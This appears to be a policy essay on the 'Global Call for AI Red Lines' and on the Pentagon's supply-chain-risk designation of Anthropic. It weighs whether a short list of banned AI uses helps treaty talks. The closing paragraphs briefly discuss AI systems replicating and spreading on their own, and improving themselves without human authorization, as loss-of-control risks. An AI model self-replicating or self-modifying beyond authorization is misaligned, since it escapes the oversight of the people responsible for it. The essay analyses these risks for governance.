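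The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by 2 votes to 1. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

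The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This creates a problem for any company's own list of prohibited uses. The government may treat a company as a threat if it can influence a model after delivery, but without that ability the company has little besides its contract to enforce its limits. A law would avoid this problem because it would bind every supplier without giving any of them special power over the armed forces.

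Customers can also easily get round private limits by changing supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. It said that the agreement excluded the same two uses, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep the limits.

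Anthropic's refusal was still a much stronger signal than anything governments did that year. The company lost business and ended up in court, so outsiders have good reason to think it meant what it said. The US government was also less opposed to the substance of Anthropic's position than the dispute suggested. In November President Trump agreed with Xi that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, so he may have objected only to a contractor insisting on it.

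### Is a short list worth the effort?

The organisers argue that red lines are a minimum that even rival governments can accept, because none of them wants a disaster that crosses borders. They also report that the same six kinds of risk came up independently at each of six workshops in five countries. This is weak evidence of agreement among states, because the organisers chose whom to invite, and it is much easier to agree that loss of control is dangerous than to agree on which systems to forbid because of it.

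Schelling's argument that flat bans make good focal points supports the campaign better. A short list is also easier to remember and harder to trade away clause by clause, though the night in Geneva showed that diplomats can trade away a flat ban too.

Sceptics worry that negotiating a list takes effort away from verification, and diplomatic time is limited. If each of the organisers' ten examples needed the 25 days that the fifty states wanted for autonomous weapons, the talks would take 250 days, and a small country might have two people to send. But the events of 2026 do not suggest that the list held verification back. The Paris signatories promised outside testing without a list, and that promise was also vague. Inspectors also need to know what to look for. The campaign itself wants any treaty to combine prohibitions with auditable verification and an independent body.

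The objection that a short list leaves the hardest risks undefined is more persuasive. Governments would most easily agree on bans that would change the least, such as those on AI-generated child abuse material, which many countries already outlaw, or on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, which hardly any leader wants. They could adopt those, announce a success and leave loss of control for later. Delay matters more for loss of control than for most risks. The organisers cite a forecast, reported by Google DeepMind in 2024, in which the median expert expected AI to be able to replicate and spread on its own by 2027, a year before the experts on autonomous weapons are due to finish their work.

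Specialists could draft the entries one at a time. The OPCW has started to list ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons, and its staff can recognise a dangerous request. Self-replication would be a sensible next entry, since testers can observe it and few legitimate products depend on it. Self-improvement, which the organisers put in the same entry, is much harder to write a rule for. AI already writes a large part of the code at leading developers, and the proposed rule would forbid only improvement without "explicit human authorization". A manager could claim to comply by approving in advance, once a year, any changes the system makes to itself.
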